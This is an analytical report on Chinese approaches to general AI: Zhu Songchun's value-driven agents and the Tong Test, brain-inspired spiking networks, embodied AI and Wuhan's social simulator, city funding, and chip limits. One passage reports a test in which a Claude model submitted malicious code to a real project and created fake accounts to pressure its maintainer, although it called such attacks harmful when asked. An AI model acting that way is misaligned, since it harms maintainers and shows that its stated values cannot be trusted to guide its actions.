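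Zhang Bo doesn't expect the combination to solve everything, because he thinks intelligence and control conflict, and that an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the defects of current systems.

### Zhu Songchun's value-driven agent

Zhu gave his longest recent statement of the case on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Chinese websites published an edited text the next day as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026) ("Zhu Songchun's 20,000-character speech"). Zhu has rejected language models as a route to AGI since the first excitement over ChatGPT, and he referred back to a talk in January 2025 in which he had questioned the reliance on big data, big compute and big models.

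In the speech, Zhu attacked two ideas that he considers marketing. One is that large models are already AGI or will soon become it. Zhu replied that these models estimate the probabilities of word sequences, and that people mistake fluent conversation for understanding. The other is that AGI will emerge once data, parameters and compute are large enough. In an interview at the conference, he compared this to a student who gets a huge pile of exam papers in advance but never learns to think (晓静, 2026, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* ["Zhu Songchun: China's AI industry should not let 'Musk worship' lead it astray"]).

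Zhu also claimed that that summer's turmoil in technology shares had confirmed his judgement. A fall in share prices may mean that investors overpaid, but it is not evidence about which technical route leads to AGI.

Zhu's definition of AGI is stricter than the usual one. He told 晓静 that a system must handle an unlimited range of tasks, set tasks for itself, and act from values that give it reasons to do something and a way to judge whether it should. A machine that could do any office job but never set its own tasks would meet the usual definition and fail Zhu's. So Zhu and a company founder could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

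#### How the agent chooses what to do

Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks" (小数据,大任务). He describes language models as the reverse, because developers train them on trillions of words to do one small task, predicting the next word. He wants an agent that can do many things after seeing few examples, as a child can.

His Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) describes such an agent as having three components, called C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and makes decisions. U covers what the agent can do, including seeing, speaking, moving and learning. V is its value system, which determines the goals it chooses.

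A much simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how U, V and C work together. A simulated child is in a kitchen where someone has spilled milk, and nobody has told it what to do. V assigns a value to each possible result, U gives the chance of achieving it, and C multiplies the two and picks the result with the highest score.

| Possible task | Value of the result | Chance of success | Score |
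|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe up the milk | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Finish a drawing | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Get biscuits from a high shelf | 7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The agent wipes up the milk. If its designers had given tidiness half the value, the first score would fall to 2.7 and the agent would draw instead. If it learned to stand on a stool, its chance of reaching the biscuits might rise to 0.9, and that task would score highest, at 6.3. A new skill can therefore change the agent's goals without new examples of which goal to choose. This is the attraction of the design, but somebody still has to supply the values, and the agent needs a reliable estimate of its own abilities.

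Hannas and colleagues point out that the design may also appeal to the Party. Officials worry that large models will produce politically unacceptable text, and developers can put approved values into V before the agent starts learning.

#### Tong Tong and its test

BIGAI's prototype is the virtual child Tong Tong (通通). In March 2026 the institute presented version 3.0, with improved spatial, cognitive and social abilities, along with a "Tong Brain" meant to connect such agents to robots. The institute itself scores some of Tong Tong's cognitive and behavioural abilities at the level of a five- or six-year-old.

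In 2024, Zhu and colleagues proposed a way of measuring such agents, the Tong Test, in the journal *Engineering*. It measures vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, as well as values in five categories that range from "elementary self-value" to "group value". The test relies on physical and social interaction in a changing environment. For example, a test in Zhu's style would involve spilling milk and observing what the agent did, rather than asking it in writing what to do.

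That requires many simulated rooms. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's simulator, which has 115 indoor scenes, a connected outdoor town and 28 kinds of interaction with objects and people. Designers laid out the first rooms by hand. Software then split homes into individual rooms, joined them at the doorways in new combinations, and moved or swapped the furniture. The designers removed any results that made no sense. Users can train and test agents on tasks ranging from navigating a room to multi-agent games.

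These figures describe the size of the test environment, not the intelligence of the agents in it. An agent that does well there could still fail in a real kitchen, partly because the simulator can supply the correct label and location of objects, which a robot has to work out from its cameras. Long tasks are also difficult because, as Sun and colleagues note, small early mistakes can grow until the whole task fails. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't correct its errors will finish a 40-step recipe only about 45% of the time.

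TongSIM also uses language models, together with hand-written rules, to control its background characters. This is consistent with Zhu's view that large models are useful tools but not a route to general intelligence. It does suggest, though, that his institute had no better way to make the characters behave plausibly.

The claim about a five-year-old's abilities would be more convincing if outsiders had done the scoring. 晓静 also notes that Tong Tong has yet to find a working business model. A 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues in *Science Advances*, on learning concepts from a few examples at a human level, is better evidence for "small data". But learning concepts is one component of intelligence, and a generally intelligent agent would have to combine it with all the others.

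### Copying the brain

Zeng Yi, who leads a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Institute of Automation, is trying to build a general AI platform from spiking neural networks. He believes people can create AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by copying the brain's structure and the mechanisms of evolution. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* traces official support for this approach to the 2017 national AI plan, which it interprets as endorsing brain-inspired AI as a path to general AI.

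An artificial neuron in an ordinary large model turns the numbers it receives into another number and passes it on. A spiking neuron builds up charge over time and stays silent until the charge reaches a threshold. It then sends a pulse and resets. In a simple version, the charge *v* at each moment is

*v(t) = 0.5 × v(t−1) + input(t)*

and the neuron fires when *v* reaches 1. Suppose it receives an input of 0.6 three times in a row. Its charge goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, and it fires. If the same three inputs arrive with gaps of two silent steps between them, the charge leaks away each time and never gets above 0.7, so the neuron stays silent. The timing of the inputs therefore carries information. A silent neuron also needs very little energy on a suitable chip, which is one reason engineers find the approach attractive. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.

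Spiking networks can also learn differently. Developers train large models by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in the network contributed to an error and adjusts them all. Under one common rule for spiking networks, a connection gets stronger if the neuron sending the signal fired just before the neuron receiving it, and weaker if it fired just after. This rule doesn't require a calculation across the whole network. Xu Bo and Pu Muming think rules like this could improve on backpropagation or even replace it.

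Three of the 24 papers that Hannas and colleagues selected are about spiking networks, and all three are from 2023. Zeng's group wrote two of them, one on evolving the circuits in a network and another on using "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think, to help agents cooperate and compete better. Xu and a colleague wrote the third, on reducing the loss of old skills while using little computing power.

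A textbook game illustrates why theory of mind helps. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 1 point, or catch a stag together, worth 5 points to each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If one hunter thinks the other will go for the stag with probability *p*, going for the stag too is worth 5*p* points on average, which is better than the hare when *p* is above 0.2. An agent that can estimate *p* by watching its partner will do better than one that ignores the partner.

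These papers deal with cooperation, forgetting and network design separately, and they are not evidence that a spiking network could write software or hold a long conversation, as large models do. Spiking networks are harder to train by backpropagation because a neuron either fires or doesn't, so a tiny change in a connection often has no effect that the method can measure. Most AI chips are also designed for the dense arithmetic of ordinary networks. No one knows which features of the brain matter for intelligence, so researchers could copy ones that don't.

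Another paper in the collection, published in *Science* in 2024 by Dai Qionghai, Fang Lu and a colleague, describes Taichi, a chip that computes with light and performs 160 trillion operations per second for each watt. The title includes that figure and links the chip to "Artificial General Intelligence". More efficient arithmetic would help almost any route to AGI, but researchers would still have to work out what to compute.

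Huang Tiejun thinks AGI will require a combination of methods. He calls what large models do "static emergence based on big data" because they learn from a fixed collection of information, whereas a brain constantly changes and a body acquires abilities by acting. He expects scaling to keep working but thinks machines also need to process information from several senses in real time.

Huang is one of the few people in this debate to give a date for AGI. According to Logogram, he has said since 2015 that it will arrive in about 2045. In 2024 he still expected that within 20 years machines would do anything humans can, orders of magnitude faster, which comes close to superintelligence. His forecast hardly changed when ChatGPT appeared, which is consistent with his view that large models supply only part of what AGI needs.

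The academy he founded, BAAI, now does much of its brain research with large models. In June 2026 it released Brainμ 1.0, a neuroscience model, and a large collection of brain data. 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026) ("BAAI conference unveils one brain, three large models and four agents") lists Brainμ 1.0 among the academy's foundation models. Such a model may help scientists understand the brain, which is a different goal from building a machine that works like one.

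### Embodied AI and the Wuhan experiment

The third alternative is to let AI learn by acting. A language model learns the word "heavy" from its relation to other words, while a robot can also learn it by trying to lift a box. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that supporters expect such systems to make up fewer facts, because physical feedback corrects their errors, and to learn social skills by dealing with people. Networked robots could share what each has learned. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call the lack of physical interaction in large models a "bottleneck on the path to AGI".

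Chinese institutions often present AGI as the end point of this work. In October 2024, the National Library of Standards issued a guide that divides the development of embodied intelligence into stages, the last of which, G5, is AGI. Officials have more immediate reasons to be interested in robots. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, wrote in April 2026 that policymakers see embodied AI as a way to drive growth, increase economic and military power, and "possibly" achieve AGI.

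Pu Muming thinks embodied AI can use large models, with a language model serving as the robot's brain. Wang Zhongyuan, who runs BAAI, is working on world models. *智源大会最清醒的一句话* ("The most clear-headed remark at the BAAI conference"; 郭添, 2026) reports that he said in June 2026 that none of the world models then topping the rankings was a true one. His example was a video generator that can show pigs flying alongside an aeroplane, because it has learned from films and not from how gravity works. Wang wants a model to predict the next physical state, such as what will happen to a coffee cup at the edge of a table, and he thinks that will take at least several more years.

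One of Wang's tests is whether a machine knows not to put an iron bowl in a microwave. Any good chatbot can answer that in words, but recognising the bowl on a cluttered counter and stopping a robot's hand in time is much harder.

#### A city as a training ground

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a two-part attempt to apply the idea to a whole city. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a high-tech zone in Wuhan announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. In November 2022 a Peking University institute opened in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator", with Zhu as chief scientist.

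The simulator is a virtual society. Its builders combine data on individuals, groups and public services, create simulated people with their own values, and let them interact in a three-dimensional model. Officials can then test a policy in the simulation before introducing it.

Suppose planners simulate closing a bridge for a month. Each simulated commuter has a home, a job and preferences about time, cost and crowding. When the bridge closes, they choose new routes, those routes fill up, and some commuters choose again until traffic settles. If the simulator predicts 40,000 extra metro passengers a day and 55,000 turn up, engineers can correct the simulated preferences to improve the next forecast.

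The developers believe that information about the whole range of human activity, collected from real life rather than the internet, will help AGI emerge, and that the AGI will then make the system work better and learn more. In the bridge example, though, the system has only become better at predicting traffic. Someone would still need to show that what it learned from commuters also helps it diagnose an illness or design a machine.

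Most of the published figures measure capacity and customers. Wuhan's AI computing centre grew from 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) in 2021 to 400 in September 2024, when it reportedly served 300 companies and had helped to develop more than 200 applications. Zhu presented version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024, and in March 2025 a BIGAI researcher said it contained millions of virtual people. Hannas and colleagues quote the developers' claims that the simulator predicts social change accurately, but give no error rate for its forecasts.

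The project is also only partly an alternative to large models. The computing centre hosts Zidong Taichu, a large multimodal model with a claimed 100 billion parameters. A simulated city has no body in the ordinary sense, although Chinese researchers use "embodied" for virtual settings as well as physical ones. The project may give Wuhan better planning tools or closer surveillance. The simulator's stated uses include "early warning" and monitoring the movement of people, although Zhu plays down any connection with the surveillance systems of Chinese cities.

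Hannas and colleagues' first report quotes Wu Zhaohui, who has served as a vice-minister of science, as saying in March 2024 that China must "explore the development of GAI in multiple ways" (多路径地探索通用人工智能发展). He gave embodied intelligence and groups of cooperating agents as examples. His remarks may help explain how these ideas reached national policy. Two years later, the Five-Year Plan used nearly the same Chinese words in its clause on exploring paths for general AI, right after mentioning embodied AI and swarm intelligence. If the drafters meant the same thing as Wu, the plan's "paths" are competing technical routes. The state could then be serious about AGI without believing that the way to get it is to buy as many chips as possible.

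### The objections after the proofs of 2026

The first CSET report came out only months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Zhu spoke four months before the strongest evidence against his view appeared. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach and Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and proved the main result in Lean, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional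 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts Zhu's claim that large models lack mathematical reasoning. Claude had no existing proof to imitate, and Lean rejects a faulty step however fluent it is. Zhu could still call this pattern matching, but if pattern matching can settle a problem that defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years, the term no longer identifies a limit on what models can do.

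The proofs count less against Zhang Bo's position. A neural network proposed the steps and a rule-based program, Lean, checked them, which is close to the combination of first- and second-generation AI that he recommends. The checking also helps explain how a model could complete such a long argument without its mistakes piling up, because Lean identifies an error at once and the model can try again. A robot can't retry in this way after it drops a glass. Because the proofs relied on a checker, they are also weak evidence that models have stopped inventing facts in subjects without one.

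Recent evidence also counts against the claim that scaling has run its course. Caixin's commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (May 2026) declared that "the brute-force era of artificial intelligence is hitting a wall". But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's data to calculate that prediction error on unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Its *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) adds that standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Better methods therefore probably contributed, as well as bigger models, which is compatible with the critics' more modest claim that size alone isn't enough.

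In July, Zhu called social intelligence the last barrier to AGI and told 晓静's readers that every large model hands in a blank exam paper on it. The second claim was already an exaggeration. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results show some social skill, though persuasion is only one such skill, and a system can be good at it without understanding people as a friend does.

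The objection about learning from few examples still stands. On a generous estimate, a child hears 100 million words by the age of ten. The low end of Tang Jie's range for Chinese developers is 30 trillion training tokens, or about 300,000 times as much language. A trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, so the inefficiency lies mainly in the original training. For someone who wants AGI in the usual sense, this inefficiency is an expense but not necessarily a barrier. It becomes a barrier where little data exists, or where a model has to keep learning on the job.

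A model's mathematical proofs are no evidence of physical skill, because it can prove a theorem without knowing how hard to grip an egg. Robots also can't practise at the speed of software. If AGI means the ability to do intellectual tasks, as it usually does, large models could reach it while robots were still clumsy. They could not under Zhu's definition, which requires physical common sense and the ability to act in an open world.

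Zhu's point about values also has some recent support. In a July 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute asked the model about such attacks separately, it often answered that they would be harmful, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Its behaviour did not reliably match its answers, which is close to what Zhu means when he says that large models have no values of their own. His agents might not do better, because a designer could set their values badly. In the kitchen example, a child that valued tidiness too highly would wipe the floor before dealing with a fire.

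## What Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen fund under the name of general AI

If Chinese officials expected any of these routes to lead to AGI soon, they would have reason to fund it. City governments publish much more about their AI spending than the national leadership does. After the Politburo endorsed general AI in April 2023, several cities used the phrase in the names of their own programmes. The spending in those programmes is a better guide to what officials expect than the names are.

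### Where the phrase appears

The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) used the term "general AI" most. Its 21 measures of May 2023 are about general AI and name it in their title. The city's English version translates the term as "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", but CSET translated it as "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" where the same title appears in the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024).

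CSET's choice fits most of the text better. In six of the measures, officials promote the "practical application of AGI technologies" in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, self-driving cars and city management. They must have had the large models of 2023 in mind. Measure 11, whose wording the Five-Year Plan's drafters may have borrowed, instead covers the basic theory of general AI and the kinds of new route that Zhu Songchun and Zeng Yi favour.

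Shanghai followed in October 2023 with measures on large models, *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023). The city's economy and informatisation commission and four other agencies wrote in the opening that they wanted to create an "innovation ecosystem" for general AI, which echoes the Politburo's sentence. They mentioned general AI once more, when they listed its basic theory as a research topic alongside AI for science, embodied AI and large models for cities.

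Shenzhen's main plan dates from March 2025, and the trade site Laoyaoba (2025) published it in full. The site's introduction to the plan mentions seizing the strategic opportunity of general AI, but none of the plan's 18 tasks uses the term "general AI". City officials aim for more than 3,000 AI companies, more than ten start-ups worth over a billion dollars, and at least 100 popular smart products.

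Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen, issued 22 measures in November 2023 to build a "general AI industry", according to InvestHK's *Guangdong issued "22 Implementation Opinions"* (2023). Here too, the term is used in its weak sense. Anhui province also announced a general AI initiative. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer pointed out that such local roadmaps covered brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning, and the Skeptic replied that the details were mostly about healthcare, government services and driverless cars.

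The cities' later programmes go by names other than general AI. Beijing moved on to "AI+" in July 2024 and to AI agents in July 2026. Shanghai's successor programme, issued in July 2025, aims to expand the use of AI. In January 2026 Shenzhen began a two-year programme for one-person AI companies, with more than ten communities for them (Shenzhen Daily, *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)*, 2026).

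### What the cities pay for

Beijing's 2023 measures don't specify funding amounts. Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission gave precise amounts in 2025. Shenzhen's amounts come from its December 2024 measures. Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024), Yicai Global's *Shenzhen to Provide Financial Support for City’s AI Sector* and the South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen showers AI companies, workers with cash to boost local industry* (2024) each reported part of those measures. A billion yuan is about $140 million.

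| | Beijing, 2023 | Shanghai, 2025 | Shenzhen, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Two public computing centres, partnerships with cloud companies | 600m yuan in vouchers | Up to 500m yuan a year for developing and training models |
| Use of models | Six fields, no sums | 300m yuan in vouchers | Up to 100m yuan a year |
| Data | Chinese training text, a crowdsourced labelling platform | 100m yuan in vouchers | 50m yuan a year |
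| People | No subsidies | Personal awards of up to 300,000 yuan | 300,000 to 1m yuan for start-ups, to attract people educated abroad |
| Safety | Help with security assessments, data protection, research ethics | Up to 20m yuan for a service platform, with safety one of several eligible purposes | One sentence on registering models and obeying the rules |

Shanghai increased its subsidies between its two programmes and extended them from developing models to using them. In 2023 the city offered organisations developing large models up to 10% off rented compute. In 2025 it raised the maximum to 30%, included companies that only use the models, and worked with the districts to offer small young firms up to 100% for a year. Eligible companies in its new "AI towns" can each get up to 1 million yuan in compute vouchers. At that maximum, the 600 million yuan would cover 600 companies. The model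 vouchers refund customers up to half of what they pay for someone else's model.

The 2025 measures list "new-generation general AI" as one of seven research fields in which Shanghai will cover up to 30% of a project's cost, capped at 50 million yuan. The other fields include chips, embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces.

The safety provisions are mostly about getting products approved. Shanghai's 2023 measures, for instance, offer companies help with security assessments if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. None of the three cities has a provision on systems that people might be unable to stop, although Shanghai's funding for "frontier" safety platforms could pay for research on that.

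### A Shenzhen voucher from plan to invoice

Shenzhen's stated goal is to become an "AI pioneer city", in part by offering training vouchers (训力券). The city's science and technology bureau, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025), set out who could apply for them in the autumn of 2025. Suppose a two-year-old company signs a 6-million-yuan contract with a computing provider on the bureau's list to train a model that reads X-rays.

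1. The company applies online with its contract, audited accounts, tax records and an explanation of what it will use the voucher for. It qualifies because it is spending at least 500,000 yuan a year.
2. The bureau checks the application, publishes the proposed awards so that people can object, and issues a voucher for up to half the contract, or 3 million yuan.
3. The company trains its model and pays the provider the other 3 million.
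4. The provider claims the rest from the bureau, following a separate guide from 深圳市科技创新局 (2026). It must supply invoices, records of the service and evidence of what the training produced, and must have no ownership ties to the company.

The voucher gives the company a discount rather than cash. The bureau pays at most half of the final bill, or 2.5 million yuan on a bill of 5 million. A firm less than a year old can get 60% off. Each company can get at most 10 million yuan a year, so the voucher covers a quarter of a 40 million yuan contract.

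Eligibility does not depend on how general the model is. A company adapting an existing model to answer customer complaints qualifies on the same terms as one building a rival to DeepSeek, though the money would make little difference to the second. Zhipu, which is based in Beijing, spent nearly 12 million yuan a day on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than the largest voucher a company can receive for a whole year.

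### What they delivered

Shenzhen's mayor, Qin Weizhong, reported in February 2026 that the city had 16.5 exaflops of AI compute. The city's compute plan for 2024–2025 had set a target of 25 by 2025, so Shenzhen reached about two-thirds of it, assuming Qin counted the same way. The city's March 2025 plan calls for more than 80 by 2026, nearly five times what Qin reported. Officials had also promised to open at least 100 new uses of AI in public services every year, and Qin reported exactly 100. Advanced chips are harder to get, so doing better on this target than on compute is only weak evidence that officials cared more about applications.

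Beijing added 38 exaflops of computing capacity in 2025, bringing its total to 60, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). The total doesn't separate public machines from private ones, so it doesn't show how much the city spent. Shanghai aimed for 100 exaflops by the end of 2025, according to 环球网's *上海:到2025年底,建成世界级人工智能产业生态* (2025) ("Shanghai to build a world-class AI industry ecosystem by the end of 2025"). The city's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025) has since set a target of 200 by 2027, with more than 70% from technology under Chinese control.

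Cities also count the large models registered with the national authorities. Shanghai's science and technology commission reports 137, and Qin reported 49 for Shenzhen. Registration means that a regulator has cleared a model for public use, but it doesn't measure the model's ability. A city could register hundreds of chatbots for banks and hospitals without getting any closer to AGI.

Beijing's main targets are for the size of its industry. The city science commission's drafting note, *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明* (北京市科委), gives a goal of 300 billion yuan for the core AI industry by 2025. The city wants 550 billion in 2026, and Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026) reported in January that it wanted more than a trillion within two years. If officials define the industry the same way each time, it would have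 to grow by about 80% in 2027 to reach a trillion. The 2024 plan's technology targets had a similar emphasis. The reporter 王 (2026) lists them as three to five foundation models, 100 good industry models and 1,000 successful applications.

Figures for announced investment funds need the most caution, because they are amounts that fund managers hope to raise and invest, partly from private sources. A robot-arm maker can also count as an AI company. In May 2023 Shenzhen promised a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan. In February 2025 it announced a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025).

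### Two national programmes

In its call for projects, which put general AI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, the industry ministry asked for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips each by 2025, according to ChinaTalk. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000. Even with identical chips and no loss of efficiency, the smaller cluster would take about eight years to do what the larger one did in a month. A cluster that size is useful for testing ideas and training modest models, but if the ministry had thought that AGI was close and depended on scaling, it would have asked for much larger clusters.

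The Bank of China's plan of January 2025 looks more like a bet on AGI. The bank promised a trillion yuan over five years, and its chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". Zhipu's chief executive and the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped chair the launch, and the main economic ministries sent representatives.

But the money is for the whole AI supply chain, including chips, data, algorithms, robotics, drones and other low-altitude aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials. The bank's trillion yuan also includes loans, which borrowers have to repay, along with bonds, insurance, leasing and equity. Spread evenly, the total comes to about $28 billion a year. ChinaTalk compares the funding with Stargate, an American data-centre project whose planned spending on compute alone was $100 billion a year.

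ChinaTalk's Believer replied, fairly, that Ge had named computing centres in China's eight official AI hubs as a priority. Those centres could one day train very large models. But banks lend to computing centres because they expect tenants to pay rent, and hospitals and carmakers can pay it just as AGI companies can.

An earlier national AI "megaproject" also spread its money thinly, dividing only about $300 million among dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk.

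### Why officials use the label

Local officials take their cues from the centre. Beijing and Shenzhen both published AI plans within weeks of the Politburo's sentence, Shenzhen's on 31 May 2023. So many places did the same that experts soon warned against rushing in and building duplicate projects, as 环球网 reported in 2023. When "AI Plus" became the national slogan, Beijing gave its next plan that name. By January 2026, Lin Jianhua, a deputy director of the city's planning commission, was saying that applications should drive AI development, according to GMT8 Press' *Lin Jianhua, Deputy Director of the Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission* (2026). If officials firmly believed in AGI themselves, they would have had less reason to change the heading of their plans each time.

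Cities also compete for companies. Shenzhen offers small firms and start-ups six months to three years of free rent, and Wuhan offers up to 20 million yuan for technical breakthroughs, according to the Global Times' *AI innovation, application high on the agenda of Shenzhen city in 2025*. A city can also welcome founders who want to build AGI by putting "general AI" in a policy's name, which costs it nothing. Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, published a draft plan in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek became famous. The plan describes general AI as the "core engine" of new productive forces (杭州市, 2025).

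Mayors also have career reasons to fund AI. Superiors decide who gets promoted in China, so a mayor needs results that they can compare with those of other mayors. Qin cited many rankings in his report. Shenzhen had the fastest growth of the largest cities, spent the largest share of its output on research, and flew the most cargo drones. It had also come first two years running in a provincial assessment of rural development. Qin promised that the AI industry's value added would grow by at least 10% in 2026. Officials also pass the pressure down. Under Beijing's July 2026 measures on agents, every district must identify its own priority, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026).

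A mayor who subsidises ordinary AI can report more companies and sales within a year, but a mayor who funded a ten-year search for AGI would probably have moved to another post before anyone knew whether it had worked. Officials who privately expect AGI face the same incentives, so the emphasis on applications is weaker evidence that officials doubt AGI than it first appears.

### What a bet on AGI would look like in a budget

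A city betting on AGI would concentrate its money on one or two research teams, or on one very large computing cluster. It would pay in advance and for years, without requiring the projects to have customers, and accept that it might lose all the money. If its officials expected success soon, they would also set aside money for consequences such as job losses.

Shenzhen's science bureau has a 2026 budget of about 10 billion yuan, with no line for general AI (深圳市科技创新局, 2026). Laboratories and other research platforms get 5.3 billion yuan, and applied research, including innovation vouchers, gets 2.84 billion. The city allows up to 500 million yuan a year for training models, which would equal only 5% of the bureau's budget if paid out in full. The bureau's three big campaigns for the year concern Chinese AI computing systems, agents that run on devices, and software and chips built on the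 open-source HarmonyOS and RISC-V designs.

Some of the laboratory money could still support work towards AGI. The Pengcheng Laboratory, which Gao Wen heads, is in Shenzhen, and the bureau doesn't publish its classified projects. But the bureau names information, biology, materials and energy as the fields for its research institutes, which is a broad range rather than a concentration on one goal.

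Of the three cities, Shanghai has the grant best suited to funding an attempt to build AGI. Under its 2025 measures, a leading scientist can set up a new kind of research institution and receive up to 500 million yuan over three to five years. The city also promises top researchers control over their technical approach, team and spending. Giving such a grant to someone trying to build AGI would be a real bet on it, but a small one. A full grant would come to between 100 and 167 million yuan a year, which Zhipu spends on research in one to two weeks.

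In their draft, Hangzhou officials proposed to support several technical routes at once and to share the cost of research that fails. Most vouchers in Shanghai and Shenzhen carry little of that risk because they refund part of the cost of what a company has already chosen to buy.

Of the three cities, Beijing has done the most for the idea of AGI itself, through measure 11 and its support for Zhu's institute. There is no published sum, so the size of that commitment is unknown. It could be small, because an institute costs far less than a huge data centre, and an official could fund an institute without expecting AGI soon. Private investors put far more money into AI than any of these programmes do. In the first half of 2026, AI companies in Beijing raised more than 95 billion yuan, about 95 times the value of all the vouchers in Shanghai's 2025 measures.

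## How chip shortages shape Chinese expectations of reaching AGI first

DeepSeek has more money than it can spend on chips. When Liang Wenfeng met investors in May 2026, he said he would ideally spend the whole funding round on Nvidia chips within six months, but didn't expect to find that many. In the leaked transcript, he says money is certainly not a problem and the one real gap between China and the United States is in resources, by which he mainly means compute. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) highlighted the same point the day after the leak.

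A shortage like this could lead people in China to expect AGI later, or to expect someone else to build it first. It also weakens a popular argument that China's lack of a giant computing cluster shows it isn't serious about AGI.

### What companies need compute for

AI companies use compute to train models, to run experiments that show how to train better ones, and to serve customers. A common rule of thumb for the cost of training is

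*C = 6 × N × D*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters active for each token, and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Liang put the largest models at about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones at a few tens of billions. The first figure is his estimate, since the leading American companies don't publish theirs.

A Chinese model with 40 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would need about 10²⁵ operations. A model with 20 times as many active parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, would need 20 times as many operations. In May DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, training the smaller model would occupy all of them for two weeks, and training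 the larger one would occupy them for about nine months.

Before a long training run, researchers test ideas on smaller models. Liang said a Chinese company could manage to train a very large model but couldn't do enough of this research first. The training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s. He also blamed the chip shortage for a gap in skill, because researchers who run fewer experiments learn less.

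Serving customers takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. All 20,000 chips running the model with 40 billion active parameters could produce at most about 9 trillion tokens a day. A company with more demand than that would have to turn customers away.

Export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, affect how Chinese companies train models, serve them to users and run experiments. For training, companies can rent computers abroad. Asia Society reports that they still train their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they reach through offshore partners. In China, Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking many together, with 8,192 in its Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote that part of the Asia Society account, considers this approach expensive but workable for training, and much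 less effective at lowering the cost of serving each token. Experiments are probably the easiest to cut, because no customer is waiting for them.

Export controls on chipmaking tools limit how many chips Huawei can make. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which China can't buy. Graylin's Chinese contacts thought a usable domestic version was about five years away.

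### The rules and sales in December 2026

The American government has repeatedly changed its rules on which chips China may buy. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits, and three months later it reversed the decision, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). It later approved sales of the much more powerful H200. Under an arrangement between Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, these chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

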